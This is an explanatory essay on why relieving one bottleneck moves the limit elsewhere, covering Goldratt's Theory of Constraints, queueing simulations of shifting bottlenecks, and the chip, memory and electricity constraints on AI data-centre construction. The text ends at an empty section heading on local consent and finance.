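# Shifting bottlenecks: why relieving one constraint moves the limit elsewhere

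## Goldratt's factory and the five focusing steps

A bottleneck is a step or input whose capacity limits the output of a whole system. Adding capacity there raises output only until another step becomes the limit. The best-known account of this effect comes from Eliyahu Goldratt (1947–2011), who trained in physics and took a doctorate in applied mathematics, according to UEN Pressbooks' *Eliyahu Goldratt*. In 1984 he and Jeff Cox published *The Goal*, a novel in which a plant manager, Alex Rogo, rescues his factory with the help of questions from a mentor called Jonah. The method in the novel is called the Theory of Constraints. In this theory, a constraint is whatever limits how much of its goal a system achieves. It is often a machine, but sometimes a shortage of customers or a company's own rule. Bai (2025) notes in *Broad and Valuable, But Not Always Applicable, Ideas in ‘The Goal’* that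 the book is on *Time*'s list of the 25 most influential business management books.

*The Goal* began as a training aid. *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007) traces it to the late 1970s, when a neighbour who made chicken coops asked Goldratt for a scheduling program. The program tripled the plant's output. Goldratt turned it into a commercial product, which about 100 companies had bought by 1985 at a minimum price of $2 million. Its schedules left some workstations idle on purpose. Most American plants judged workers by how busy they kept, so workers sometimes ignored the schedule and made parts nobody had asked for. Goldratt wrote the novel largely to persuade workers that idleness at most machines does no harm.

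### Why the limit moves

Suppose a product must pass through n steps, and that each step can handle a certain number of units a week: c1 at the first, c2 at the second, and so on. If no step can do another's work, the output of the whole is

output = min(c1, c2, ..., cn).

A constraint is binding if relaxing it slightly would raise output, and slack if it would not. The formula assumes no substitution, so more of one input cannot make up for less of another. For example, spare hours in a paint shop cannot be used to machine steel. Economists call inputs complements when substitution is hard, and the formula's minimum describes the extreme case where it is impossible. When inputs can partly replace one another, extra capacity at a less limited step still raises output somewhat.

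*The Goal*, a set of slides for an MIT OpenCourseWare course on supply chains, gives an example of the financial return from relieving a bottleneck. Departments A, B and C can handle 100, 75 and 110 units a week, and each finished unit brings $100 of profit. For $100,000, the firm can add 25 units a week at B, which would also save $20,000 a year in direct labour. Because B is the bottleneck, the firm's output would rise from 75 to 100 units a week, worth $130,000 a year. The investment would pay for itself in about nine months, or eight counting the labour saving. B's manager, who sees only the labour saving, would expect it to take five years.

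Extra capacity at B is not always a good buy. A second batch of 25 units there would take B to 125 but leave output at 100, because A can handle no more than that. If the firm instead adds 25 units at both A and B, output rises by only 10, to 110, because C becomes the limit. If capacity at A costs the same as at B, the firm spends $200,000 to gain $52,000 a year. Counting only profit from output, the payback period is nearly four years, compared with nine months for the first investment. The payback is longer because the first investment used up the slack in the other departments, so later ones have to add capacity there too.

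After the first purchase, A and B both limit output, at 100 units each. Losing a unit of capacity at either one costs the firm $100, but adding a unit at only one gains nothing. A manager who tested them by adding capacity to one department at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### The five steps in the novel's plant

*The Goal* reduces the management of such a system to a cycle. In the wording that Pretorius, in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC’s five focusing steps*, calls the more common one, the steps run roughly as follows:

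1. Identify the system's constraint.
2. Decide how to exploit it, that is, how to get the most from it as it is.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision, so that the other steps run at the constraint's pace.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity to it.
5. If this has broken the constraint, go back to the first step, and do not let inertia become the new constraint.

Goldratt judged each step by its effect on throughput, which he defined as the rate at which the system makes money through sales, so unsold parts do not count.

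The two bottlenecks in Alex's plant are the NCX-10, an automated machine that replaced three older ones, and the furnaces that heat-treat parts. The accountancy body ACCA describes how his team exploits them. The NCX-10 had been idle during breaks, so workers now set it up before they leave and it runs while they eat. Finished parts had sat in the furnaces for long stretches because supervisors had sent the workers to other machines. Alex now stations people at the furnaces permanently, even though they will sometimes have nothing to do.

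Subordination is harder to accept, since most of the factory must do less than it could. The novel explains it with a group of boys on a hike. The slowest, Herbie, walks in the middle, and the boys in front pull away until the line is dangerously long. Taking the pack off his back helps, but he is still the slowest. Alex's children suggest that Herbie beat a drum for the others to march to, or that a rope join everyone together. In the plant, the bottleneck likewise sets the pace, and the other machines must not run ahead of it. Alex first tries to do this with tags. Parts bound for a bottleneck carry a red tag and other parts a green one, and every machinist works on red before green.

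Alex at first believes that to elevate the NCX-10 he must buy another, which he cannot afford. Jonah reminds him that the older machines still work, though slowly, and a sister plant gives him some idle ones for free. For the furnaces, the firm sends part of the heat treatment to an outside contractor. Both measures are small-scale substitution. Applying the min formula had meant assuming that only the NCX-10 could do its work, which was false.

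Jonah has good reasons for leaving extra capacity until the fourth step, though ACCA remarks that organisations often jump straight to it. Exploiting a constraint brings an immediate gain from capacity the firm already pays for, whereas new capacity has a lead time, the delay between deciding to add it and being able to use it. Suppose that department B in the MIT example stands idle for one hour in ten. Running it throughout would yield about 83 units a week instead of 75, worth some $43,000 a year, without any purchase. Pretorius adds that managers in a complicated organisation may pick the wrong constraint. If they subordinate the plant to the wrong machine, they soon notice the mistake because the true constraint cannot keep up, but if they start by buying a second machine, they find out only after they have paid for it.

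### False bottlenecks and old rules

The tags work for a while, and then Alex's staff report new bottlenecks at machines that used to have spare capacity. According to LitCharts' study guide to *The Goal*, Jonah finds at least a month's worth of parts waiting in front of the NCX-10. The plant has kept feeding material to every machine so that nobody looks idle. Because red-tagged parts always come first, the machinists spend most of their time on parts that the NCX-10 cannot yet process. They never get to the green-tagged parts, so final assembly runs short of them.

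The shortage came from the priority rule combined with the habit of keeping everyone busy. No machine had lost capacity, so the numbers in the min formula were unchanged. If Alex had taken the queues as a sign of new bottlenecks and gone on to elevate, he would have bought capacity at steps that already had slack.

His remedy is to control the release of material. Parts take about two weeks to travel from the start of the line to the bottleneck, so the plant tracks what the bottleneck consumes and releases only what it will need two weeks later. It releases the other parts by the same method, based on what final assembly needs. Later the plant also halves its batch sizes for parts that do not pass through a bottleneck. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this cuts the time parts spend in the plant from 6–8 weeks to 3–4 and helps raise throughput by a further 15%.

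The accounts then show the cost per part rising. Smaller batches need more set-ups, which the accounting rules count as direct labour, and the rules also allocate overhead in proportion to direct labour. The plant is actually spending no more than before, because the workers doing the extra set-ups would otherwise have been idle. A manager who trusted the reported cost per part would have gone back to large batches. Watson and colleagues would class such a rule as a policy constraint, rather than a physical one (too little capacity) or a market one (too little demand). By the end of the novel, Alex faces a market constraint because the plant can make more than it sells, and the work moves to marketing. ACCA expects most firms to reach a market constraint eventually.

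The fifth step warns against inertia, a term Pretorius finds interpreted in two ways in the literature. Some writers take it to mean complacency, a failure to look for the next constraint. Goldratt meant more specifically that people keep following rules made for a constraint that no longer exists. Blackstone (2001), in *Theory of constraints*, gives the example of a line of six workstations that can make 10 items an hour for a market that buys 8. The market is the constraint, so the right rule is to release material at the pace of sales. The firm then hires a salesperson, and demand rises to 12. Now the constraint is the fourth workstation, which can process only 10 items an hour. If the firm keeps releasing material at the pace of sales, two more unfinished items will join the queue every hour.

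Managers can also choose where the limit is. Blackstone's firm might want to raise the fourth workstation to 12 an hour but keep it as the constraint, since everyone knows how to schedule around it. The second workstation also handles 12, so the firm would have to expand it too, because the other steps need spare capacity to make up for chance delays. Pretorius goes further and suggests that a firm choose how many orders to accept and build enough capacity everywhere to serve that number well. Business schools do this when they fix the number of seats before admitting anyone.

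### Linear programming and the charge that none of this is new

Operations researchers had a mathematical version of this reasoning before Goldratt. Linear programming finds the plan that maximises some quantity, such as profit, within a set of limits, such as hours of machine time. The course notes *Duality* define each limit's shadow price as the amount the best achievable result rises when that limit is loosened by one unit, which is zero for any limit that does not bind. In the original MIT example, a unit of weekly capacity has a shadow price of $100 at B and zero at A or C. These prices hold only within a limited range. B's is $100 for the first 25 units added and zero after that. UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VII* also stress that such results assume only one thing about the problem changes.

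Blackstone notes that a constraint in linear programming is anything that might limit the system, whereas Goldratt uses the word for something that is limiting it now.

Blackstone's imaginary company, Widgets, Inc., shows how close they are in practice. It makes three products, and weekly demand is 50 units of X, 75 of Y and 100 of Z. Meeting that demand would take 3,625 minutes a week at workstation D, which has only 2,400 available. No other workstation is short of time.

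| Product | Margin in the cost accounts | Price less materials | Minutes needed at D | Price less materials, per minute at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $50 | 15 | $3.33 |
| Y | $30 | $70 | 25 | $2.80 |
| Z | $25 | $45 | 10 | $4.50 |

If the company ranks its products by the margins in its accounts, it makes all the Y it can sell, then 52 Z in the remaining time, and no X. That plan brings in $7,590 a week after materials, but operating expenses are $8,000, so the company loses $410. If it instead ranks the products by what they earn per minute at D, Y moves from first place to last. The company then makes 100 Z, 50 X and 26 Y, brings in $8,820 and earns a profit of $820. A linear program using the same figures gives the same plan.

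This is one reason critics say the theory is old work under a new name. *The Theory of Constraints in Academia* (Balakrishnan, Cheng and Trietsch, 2008) treats it as an open debate how much of the theory is a "refocus" of existing ideas. Pretorius, who defends the five steps, reads the paper as highly critical, with two main charges: the theory contains nothing new, and using it may lead firms to overemphasise some issues and ignore others.

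The usual reply is that a linear program takes its limits as given, while people following the five steps try to change them. In *Synergies from spreadsheet linear programming used with the theory of constraints*, Mabin and Gibson (1998) used both together at a food-processing plant. According to Pretorius, they argue that the steps led to far better results than linear programming alone would have. The Widgets example supports this. The program treats the 2,400 minutes at D as fixed, but someone following the second step would ask whether D could run through the lunch break. An extra half hour a day would allow six more Y a week, worth $420, and raise the profit by half. This reply seems right as a defence of the routine, though it means conceding the mathematics.

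Trietsch (2004) raises a more damaging objection in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, arguing that the method contradicts itself. Goldratt forbids balancing a plant's capacities, because he wants one known constraint with ample capacity around it. But each time a firm elevates its constraint, it brings that step closer to the others, so more and more steps are likely to limit output. The MIT departments, for example, begin with capacities 35 units apart, and one sensible investment narrows the gap to 10. Trietsch also objects to keeping a single bottleneck always busy, because this requires allowing many jobs into the system. In a simple queueing model with equal average rates of arrival and service, keeping the bottleneck at work 99% of the time means allowing up to 99 jobs in the system, and 99.9% means allowing up to 999. He proposes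 that firms instead weigh the cost of each resource against how often it limits output. Trietsch (2005) still calls the method a useful focusing heuristic with an impressive track record, though "not really a theory".

### What happened at firms that adopted it

The reported results should be read with caution. Mabin and Balderstone (2003), in *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*, pooled the available figures from more than 80 applications and found significant improvements in both operational and financial performance. Despite extensive searches, they found no reports of failure. But their subtitle describes the cases as successful, and the cases came from published literature, where firms that gained nothing would have had little reason to appear. Accounts of single firms have the same weakness. Kent Moore Cabinets of Texas adopted Goldratt's scheduling method in 1989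 and, according to Blackstone, went from $6 million to $10 million in sales within a year with the same 120 employees, but nobody can say how its sales would have changed without the method.

Watson and colleagues report that several plants had trouble with Goldratt's original scheduling software. M&M Mars sued the company that sold it, claiming that the seller should have known the software did not suit the Mars plant, and the parties settled. The published average therefore shows that large gains are possible, but it is a poor guide to what a typical adopter could expect.

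Controlled comparisons have not yet settled the matter. Watson and colleagues cite several in which Goldratt's methods beat rival systems, but they also list studies that disagree about how the methods compare with just-in-time production, in which each step makes parts only when the next one calls for them. Two found that Goldratt's approach gave more output with less inventory, another found the opposite, and a fourth found that the result depended on how much inventory the plant held. Watson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to researchers' differing definitions of what counted as applying the method. In a 2003 survey, fewer than 5% of American manufacturing facilities used it to drive their improvement efforts, and only one of the 42 that did said it had finished the change.

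### Taut and slack constraints outside the factory

The idea does not depend on Goldratt's method, and people have applied it well beyond manufacturing. The researcher and essayist John Wentworth describes constraints as taut or slack, like ropes. In one of his examples, making aspirin uses one mole of salicylic acid and one mole of acetic anhydride per mole of product. A chemist who starts with one mole of the acid and two of the anhydride gains nothing from a third mole of anhydride. Wentworth acknowledges that real constraints are seldom this absolute. A reaction may stop short of completion, and then more of either ingredient yields a little extra aspirin. Tautness is then a matter of degree, measured by how much output an extra unit would add.

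He applies this to modern economies. Over roughly the past fifty years, travel has become ordinary and communication cheap, so a small business can sell to a whole country and a phone app can match any driver in a city with any passenger. People can usefully deal with far more others than before, but their capacity to keep track of them has hardly changed. Wentworth argues that as the limits of distance and communication relaxed, coordination became a tauter constraint. By coordination he means finding the right people and getting them to act together.

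His evidence is what people pay for coordination. Jobs that consist mainly of coordinating others tend to be well paid, and within them those who handle more complicated problems tend to earn more. Many of the most valuable technology start-ups make their money by matching buyers with sellers. In effect, he treats pay as a shadow price. But an intermediary can also earn a great deal by making itself hard to avoid and then charging for access, so high pay for coordinators may reflect market power rather than a real scarcity of coordination.

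## Bottlenecks that move by chance in factory simulations

The departments in the MIT example had fixed weekly capacities, so the bottleneck did not move until somebody bought more capacity. Real machines take longer on some parts than others, and parts arrive irregularly. As a result, the place where work piles up can change within hours, even though each machine's average capacity is unchanged. Researchers call this a shifting or wandering bottleneck. It is unrelated to the shifting bottleneck procedure of Adams, Balas and Zawack (1988), an algorithm for scheduling jobs one machine at a time.

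Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, simulated a line of four machines at Toyota's central research laboratories. Every part goes through the machines in the same order, and any number of parts can wait in front of each. Parts arrive every 1.25 seconds on average. The third machine averages 1.1 seconds a part and the others 1 second, so the third is busy 88% of the time and the others 80%. All the times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely. A machine that averages 1 second takes more than 3 seconds on about one part in twenty.

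Suppose the second machine happens to get several slow parts in a row. A queue grows in front of it, and the third machine runs out of work. When the second machine catches up, the parts reach the third machine in a bunch, and the queue forms there instead.

Over a long run, the supply of parts limits output, as Roser and colleagues acknowledge. Parts arrive at 0.8 a second, and the line finishes them at that rate because even the third of its four machines could handle 0.91. The speed of the machines determines how long parts wait. Roser and colleagues also say that a faster third machine would raise throughput, but this is true only if more parts arrive.

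### The longest queue

Lawrence and Buss (1994), in *Shifting Production Bottlenecks*, define a machine's bottleneck probability as the long-run share of time that it has more jobs in its queue than any other machine. They calculate it for a Jackson network, a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times. In this model, a machine that is busy a fraction ρ of the time has k jobs, including the one in process, with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^k. At any moment, the number of jobs at one machine is independent of the numbers at the others.

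For the four-machine line, the probability that the third machine has the most jobs is therefore the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

0.12 × 0.88^k × (1 − 0.8^k)^3.

The first two factors give the chance that the third machine has exactly k jobs, and the last gives the chance that all the others have fewer. The sum, about 0.39, is the chance that the third machine, the slow one, has the most jobs. Each of the faster machines has the most about 17% of the time, and ties account for the rest. At a random moment, the longest queue is therefore more likely to be at one of the three faster machines than at the slow one.

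Lawrence and Buss conclude that bottlenecks inevitably shift wherever there is randomness. They say common reactions, such as expediting, extra labour and overtime, take up managers' attention and disrupt other work centres. In their simulations, several common policies for coping with shifting bottlenecks made the shifting worse, while extra capacity at the non-bottleneck machines reduced it.

The formula shows how both results can arise. If a manager speeds up the third machine to 1 second a part, all four machines become equally likely to have the longest queue, and the bottleneck shifts as much as it can on this line. If the manager instead leaves the third machine alone and cuts the others to 0.8 seconds a part, the third has the longest queue 58% of the time, up from 39%. The spare capacity at the other machines, called protective capacity, makes shifts rarer but doesn't end them.

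However, a line can perform better even when its bottleneck shifts more. Bringing the third machine down to 1 second maximises shifting, but it also cuts the average time a part spends in the line from about 24 seconds to 20. Shifting alone is therefore a poor basis for judging the change.

### The active-period method

The bottleneck can be hard to find from queue lengths because many machines have little or no room for waiting parts. Also, if material arrives faster than the plant can use it, every queue ahead of the bottleneck fills up, and their lengths no longer distinguish one machine from another. Utilisation, the share of time a machine is busy, is only a long-run average and is often nearly equal at several machines.

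Roser and colleagues instead measure how long each machine has been active without interruption. A machine counts as active while it works, changes tools or undergoes repair, since other machines may have to wait for it during that time. It is inactive while it waits for a part to arrive or for somebody to remove a finished one. At any moment, they treat the machine with the longest uninterrupted active period as the bottleneck, because the longer a machine goes without waiting, the more likely it is to be holding up the others.

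Suppose that machine 1 is active from second 0 to second 10, machine 2 from second 7 to second 20, and the others only briefly. Machine 1 is the sole bottleneck until second 7, and machine 2 is the sole bottleneck from second 10. During the three-second overlap, the bottleneck counts as shifting from one to the other. Someone watching live cannot fully apply this rule, because at second 8 machine 2 has been active for only one second and nobody knows that it will run for another twelve.

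The simulation of the four-machine line covered 100,000 seconds after a warm-up period and gave these results:

| Machine | Average time per part | Sole bottleneck | Shifting bottleneck | Sole or shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s | 12.67% | 20.43% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 6.73% | 15.93% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 1.1 s | 32.54% | 29.27% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 7.25% | 15.23% | 22.5% |

The slow machine is the main bottleneck, but it is the sole one only about a third of the time. The first machine limits the line more often than the second or fourth, although all three are equally fast. Roser and colleagues suggest this is because a delay at the start can starve more machines further down the line. A second simulation supports this explanation. When parts moved between the same four machines in random order, the three faster machines had nearly equal shares, between 25% and 27%.

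In the four-machine line, the bottleneck shifted 16,000 times by the active-period method and 27,000 times by queue length. A queue changes with every arrival and departure, so when two queues are about equally long, which one is longer can change several times in a few seconds. By the active-period method, the bottleneck shifts only when another machine has a longer unbroken run of work. During one shift from machine 1 to machine 3, for example, machine 2 briefly had the longest queue, but it never became the bottleneck by the active-period method because its run of work was shorter than those of machines 1 and 3.

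The difference matters to plants that move staff or other resources to whichever machine is limiting output, since each move takes working time. Even with 16,000 shifts, the bottleneck moves once for every five parts, which is far too often to follow. The comparison shows that the active-period method gives steadier answers, but Roser and colleagues did not test whether a plant that followed those answers would produce more.

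Their best evidence for the method comes from a more complicated system with seven machines and limited storage. Two of the machines were busy 94% and 89% of the time, too close to tell from utilisation which was the main bottleneck. By the active-period method, the first was a sole or shifting bottleneck 82% of the time and the second 30%.

### A measure of shiftiness

Lawrence and Buss also proposed a single number for how evenly a system's machines share the role of bottleneck. In the form that Roser and colleagues use, it is

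β = 1 − cv/√n,

where n is the number of machines and cv is the coefficient of variation of their bottleneck shares, meaning the sample standard deviation divided by the mean. If one machine is always the bottleneck, cv equals √n and β is 0. If all machines have equal shares, cv is 0 and β is 1.

The sole-bottleneck shares in the four-machine line are 12.67, 6.73, 32.54 and 7.25%. Their mean is 14.80% and their sample standard deviation is 12.13 percentage points, so their coefficient of variation is 0.82. Dividing this by √4 gives 0.41, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a β of 0.59. The seven-machine system has a lower β, 0.24, because its main bottleneck is more distinct.

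Two systems' scores are comparable only if both are calculated from the same kind of share. The same run of the four-machine line scores 0.74 with the sole-or-shifting shares. The score also doesn't depend on how often the bottleneck moves. Two machines that swap the role every second get the same score as two that swap it every month, although a manager could easily follow the monthly change.

### Rival definitions

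Adding capacity at a busy machine or one with a long queue does not always help. In an example from Mukherjee and Chatterjee's *Unified Concept of Bottleneck* (2006), 12 customers an hour arrive at server A, which can serve 6 an hour, and then go on to server B, which can serve only 4. Both servers are always busy, and the queue grows by 6 an hour at A and by 2 at B. Extra capacity at A would not increase output, because B would still serve only 4 an hour.

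They therefore define a bottleneck by its shadow price, the gain from loosening a limit, but with two changes. They average the gain over an increase of any size, so a limit counts if a larger addition would help, even if the first extra unit brings nothing. They also allow several limits to form one bottleneck. By this definition, departments A and B in the MIT example together form the bottleneck after the first purchase.

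Other researchers define bottlenecks similarly. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, look for the machine to which the system's production rate is most sensitive. Glasserman and Wang (1999), in *Fill-Rate Bottlenecks in Production-Inventory Networks*, distinguish the most heavily used facility from the one where additional resources would have the greatest effect.

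When processing times vary at random, speeding up any machine usually has some effect. In the Jackson model of the four-machine line, cutting the third machine's average time by a tenth of a second reduces the time each part spends in the line by about 4.2 seconds. The same cut at the first machine saves 1.8 seconds. The third machine is the better place to start if both improvements cost the same, but a firm that could improve the first at a third of the cost would save more time for its money there.

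### Balance, protective capacity or a chosen constraint

Goldratt's principle is that an hour saved away from the bottleneck "is a mirage". Trietsch argues that this fails whenever capacities vary at random, because no single machine then determines how the system performs. He would therefore give every resource some spare capacity.

Pretorius defends having a single constraint and warns that balanced capacity "will destroy flow". That depends on how heavily the line is loaded. Four machines that each average 1 second a part are balanced, and with parts arriving every 1.25 seconds, they have an average of four jobs each. If parts arrived fast enough to keep the machines busy 99% of the time, each would have an average of 99 jobs. Flow suffers when machines have too little spare capacity, as every machine does in a balanced line that is nearly full.

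Equal capacities are still usually uneconomical. Lawrence and Buss (1995), in *Economic Analysis of Production Bottlenecks*, conclude that trying to control bottlenecks by balancing production will usually be "economically counterproductive". They find that a cost-minimising plant will have bottlenecks whenever its resources differ in price, speed or the rate at which jobs reach them.

In the Jackson model, suppose that each unit of a machine's speed costs c, each second a part spends there costs h, and parts arrive at rate λ. The cheapest speed is then λ + √(hλ/c), where the second term is the spare capacity. If capacity costs four times as much at one machine as at another, the firm should keep half as much spare capacity there. By this rule, if capacity at the third machine cost about 3.4 times as much as at the others, the four-machine line would already have the right proportions, and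 equalising the four machines would waste money.

Trietsch, like Lawrence and Buss, would use costs to decide how much spare capacity each machine has, though he calls for "economic balance" and they speak of an "economic bottleneck".

The remaining option is to keep the constraint at a chosen step by expanding the other steps before they become the limit, as Blackstone's firm might do to keep it at the fourth workstation. Pretorius distinguishes the protective capacity this requires from excess capacity, which is more than the firm needs to absorb disruptions. Keeping the constraint in place lets the firm keep its scheduling rules, which is worth the cost where the rules are hard to change and spare capacity is cheap. In a random system, though, the firm can only make the chosen step the usual bottleneck.

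### The direction of a shift

Thürer, Qu and colleagues point out in *Deconstructing Bottleneck Shiftiness* that earlier research had not established that shifting is harmful, though much of this debate assumes it. Adding protective capacity reduces shifting but also makes the plant less busy, so a comparison cannot easily separate the effects of these two changes. They instead simulated a line of seven stations and placed the slowest at a different position in each experiment.

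The bottleneck's position mattered when the plant held jobs back to limit the work on the floor, but made almost no difference when the plant released jobs as soon as they arrived. One method of holding jobs back is Goldratt's drum-buffer-rope, which caps the number of released jobs that the bottleneck has not yet finished. At one setting of the cap, jobs spent an average of 13.9 time units on the floor when the first station was the slowest and 17.5 when the last was. Thürer and colleagues conclude that performance is likely to improve when the bottleneck shifts upstream, towards the start of the line, and to worsen when it shifts downstream.

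Customers may not notice this gain, because jobs took about 18.3 time units in both cases when the wait before release is counted. Another method, which caps the work at every station, shortened the total to 16.1 units with the slowest station first, compared with 17.9 with it last. But the average delay past the due date was then three times as long, at 0.36 units compared with 0.12.

A plant may also be controlling the wrong station. Thürer and Stevenson, in *Bottleneck-Oriented Order Release with Shifting Bottlenecks*, simulated a seven-station line in which the release rule always treated the fourth station as the bottleneck, wherever the slowest station was. Under drum-buffer-rope, this mistake had almost no effect on performance when the slowest station was upstream of the fourth, but it hurt performance when the slowest station was downstream.

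This is because the cap counts jobs only until they leave the fourth station. A queue at the second station uses up the cap and slows the release of new work, but a queue at the sixth can grow unchecked. Trietsch had made the same point with a column of marching soldiers, where a rope ties the front soldier to the slowest. If a soldier behind the slowest one twists an ankle, nothing stops the rest of the column from marching on. His remedy is to tie the rope to the last soldier, regardless of who is slowest. In a factory, this means capping the number of jobs in the whole line.

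Thürer and Stevenson are more cautious, because a cap that covers many stations gives less control over where jobs collect. They advise managers not to overreact to upstream shifts, to consider controlling release from a point somewhat downstream of the usual bottleneck, and to keep enough protective capacity beyond that point. Their advice applies to drum-buffer-rope. Under a rule that capped hours of work instead of the number of jobs, controlling the true bottleneck clearly outperformed controlling any other station. Their model left out breakdowns and scrap, and the same station was slowest throughout each run, so they did not test how a plant copes while the bottleneck is moving.

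## Chips, memory and electricity in the AI build-out

In the simulated factories the bottleneck moved by chance within seconds, but in the construction of AI data centres it moves over months and years, because firms keep adding capacity and demand keeps outgrowing some part of it. In *The AI Bullwhip*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) describes the popular account of the shortages since 2023 as a relay race, in which graphics processors ran short first, then memory, then ordinary processors and then storage. Others add electricity at the end. Prices and queues support part of this sequence, but by 2026 several inputs were scarce at once.

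### Processors, packaging and memory

Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel, which suits them to training and running AI models. Demand jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and according to Tunguz, the rent for an Nvidia H100, then the leading AI chip, passed $9 an hour. A high rent shows that finished chips are scarce, but not why. The research group Epoch AI notes in its *AI chip components documentation* that a count of chips cannot show which part of the supply chain limits production.

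An AI chip's logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supplies data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on one base, mostly using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's CoWoS process. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output that year.

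The packaging estimate is good evidence of a bottleneck because it compares use with capacity. The memory estimate is weaker because Epoch measures the supply of HBM by the dollar size of the market. A share above 90% mostly shows that few companies outside AI buy HBM, which could be just as true in a glut. The figure for logic dies does not prove that TSMC had idle production lines, since other products also use advanced dies and AI firms may have been able to outbid the makers of those products.

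Packaging capacity grew about fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, but memory supply did not keep up. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in April 2026, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

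Tunguz cites a filing in which the memory maker Micron reported that prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, had risen by more than 60% in one quarter of 2026. Prices rose partly because manufacturers converted production lines to relieve the HBM shortage. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so these conversions made ordinary memory scarce.

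The limit can also move because customers start using AI differently. Training clusters typically had one ordinary processor (CPU) for every eight GPUs. According to Tunguz, AI agents need a ratio closer to one to one because they run programs and call other software. Intel's average price for server CPUs rose 27% over the year to early 2026 while the number it sold fell, which suggests short supply.

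In March 2026 the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that the bottleneck might be returning to chip manufacturing and compared its shifts to whack-a-mole, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026). He did not regard power as the ultimate constraint.

### Electricity and the grid

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, or some 3% of world demand. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but cannot deliver it to new sites quickly. Before connecting a large power plant or customer, a grid operator simulates how the addition would change the flow of power and works out which equipment needs upgrading. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for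 a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue.

Waiting for grid power is costly enough that some firms generate their own. When the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. Fortune (2026) reported in September that new data centres might have to wait years for full service or accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. According to Tunguz, the transformers that power plants need to feed the grid take nearly three years to arrive, and GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have sold all the turbines they can make through 2029.

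Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes the fullest case that money can solve the power constraint. In a leading data centre, chips cost about ten times as much as power. If the price of power tripled, the combined bill would rise by only about 18%, so a firm that can afford the chips can afford to pay more to get power sooner. Small gas turbines, for example, can cost over 50% more than large ones but take 18–24 months from order to operation instead of 36–48. Epoch assumes that American AI will need as much as 100 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens alone planned to make more than 200 GW of turbines by then, though for all kinds of customers worldwide. Epoch expects power to delay construction by months rather than years.

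The IEA is less confident about on-site gas. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case some fail, and the IEA calculates that it must install 30–70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines were already scarce, with orders up 70% in 2025. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building. It expects such plants to supply 15–27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, far less than Epoch's 100 GW. Epoch suggests that AI firms could also buy turbines that others have ordered. That would help a firm that needs turbines quickly, but the total supply won't grow until the factories expand.

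If electricity alone had limited the build-out, unused chips should have piled up. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. These figures rest on assumed delays, not counts of idle chips. At CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, the delay fell during 2025 from about three months to a matter of weeks, which is evidence against a worsening power shortage there. Chip sales also kept growing. In November 2026 NVIDIA reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year, although revenue also reflects prices and does not show whether the chips are running.

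People who see chips and memory as the main limit and people who see electricity as the main limit are partly talking about different years. A firm that buys memory in 2026 may need it for servers due to start within months, whereas a large turbine ordered at the same time may not arrive until 2030. Both can be scarce and expensive in 2026, but only the memory limits what runs that year. The evidence suggests that memory and chips are the main limit in 2026, except at sites where a finished building is waiting for its electricity connection. Electricity is more likely to be the limit for projects that have yet to secure a site.

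### Phantom demand

Some of the queue for electricity is not real demand. In October 2025 data centres were requesting 143.5 GW from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Its record supply to all customers was 85.9 GW. Joining the queue costs little, so developers apply before they have customers, or at several places for the same project. Works in Progress reports that applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. If the Texas data centres withdrew at that rate, about 40 GW would remain, still nearly half the record.

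Speculative requests to connect to the grid can delay real projects. Grid operators take requests in order of arrival, and when one applicant withdraws, they may have to redo the studies for those behind it. This first-come, first-served rule makes the shortage worse, as the tags did in Alex Rogo's plant. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue so that developers with serious projects could move ahead of speculative ones.

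Tunguz suspects over-ordering in hardware too. In what economists call the bullwhip effect, a rise in final demand causes much larger swings in orders further up a slow supply chain. Memory makers went through such a swing when they cut production by up to 40% in the slump before the present shortage. But the long order books Tunguz cites do not show how many current orders are duplicates. Rental prices are better evidence of real demand, because customers pay for every hour. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the use of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Although duplicate requests exaggerated the grid shortage, the shortage of working AI chips was real.

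### Local consent and finance

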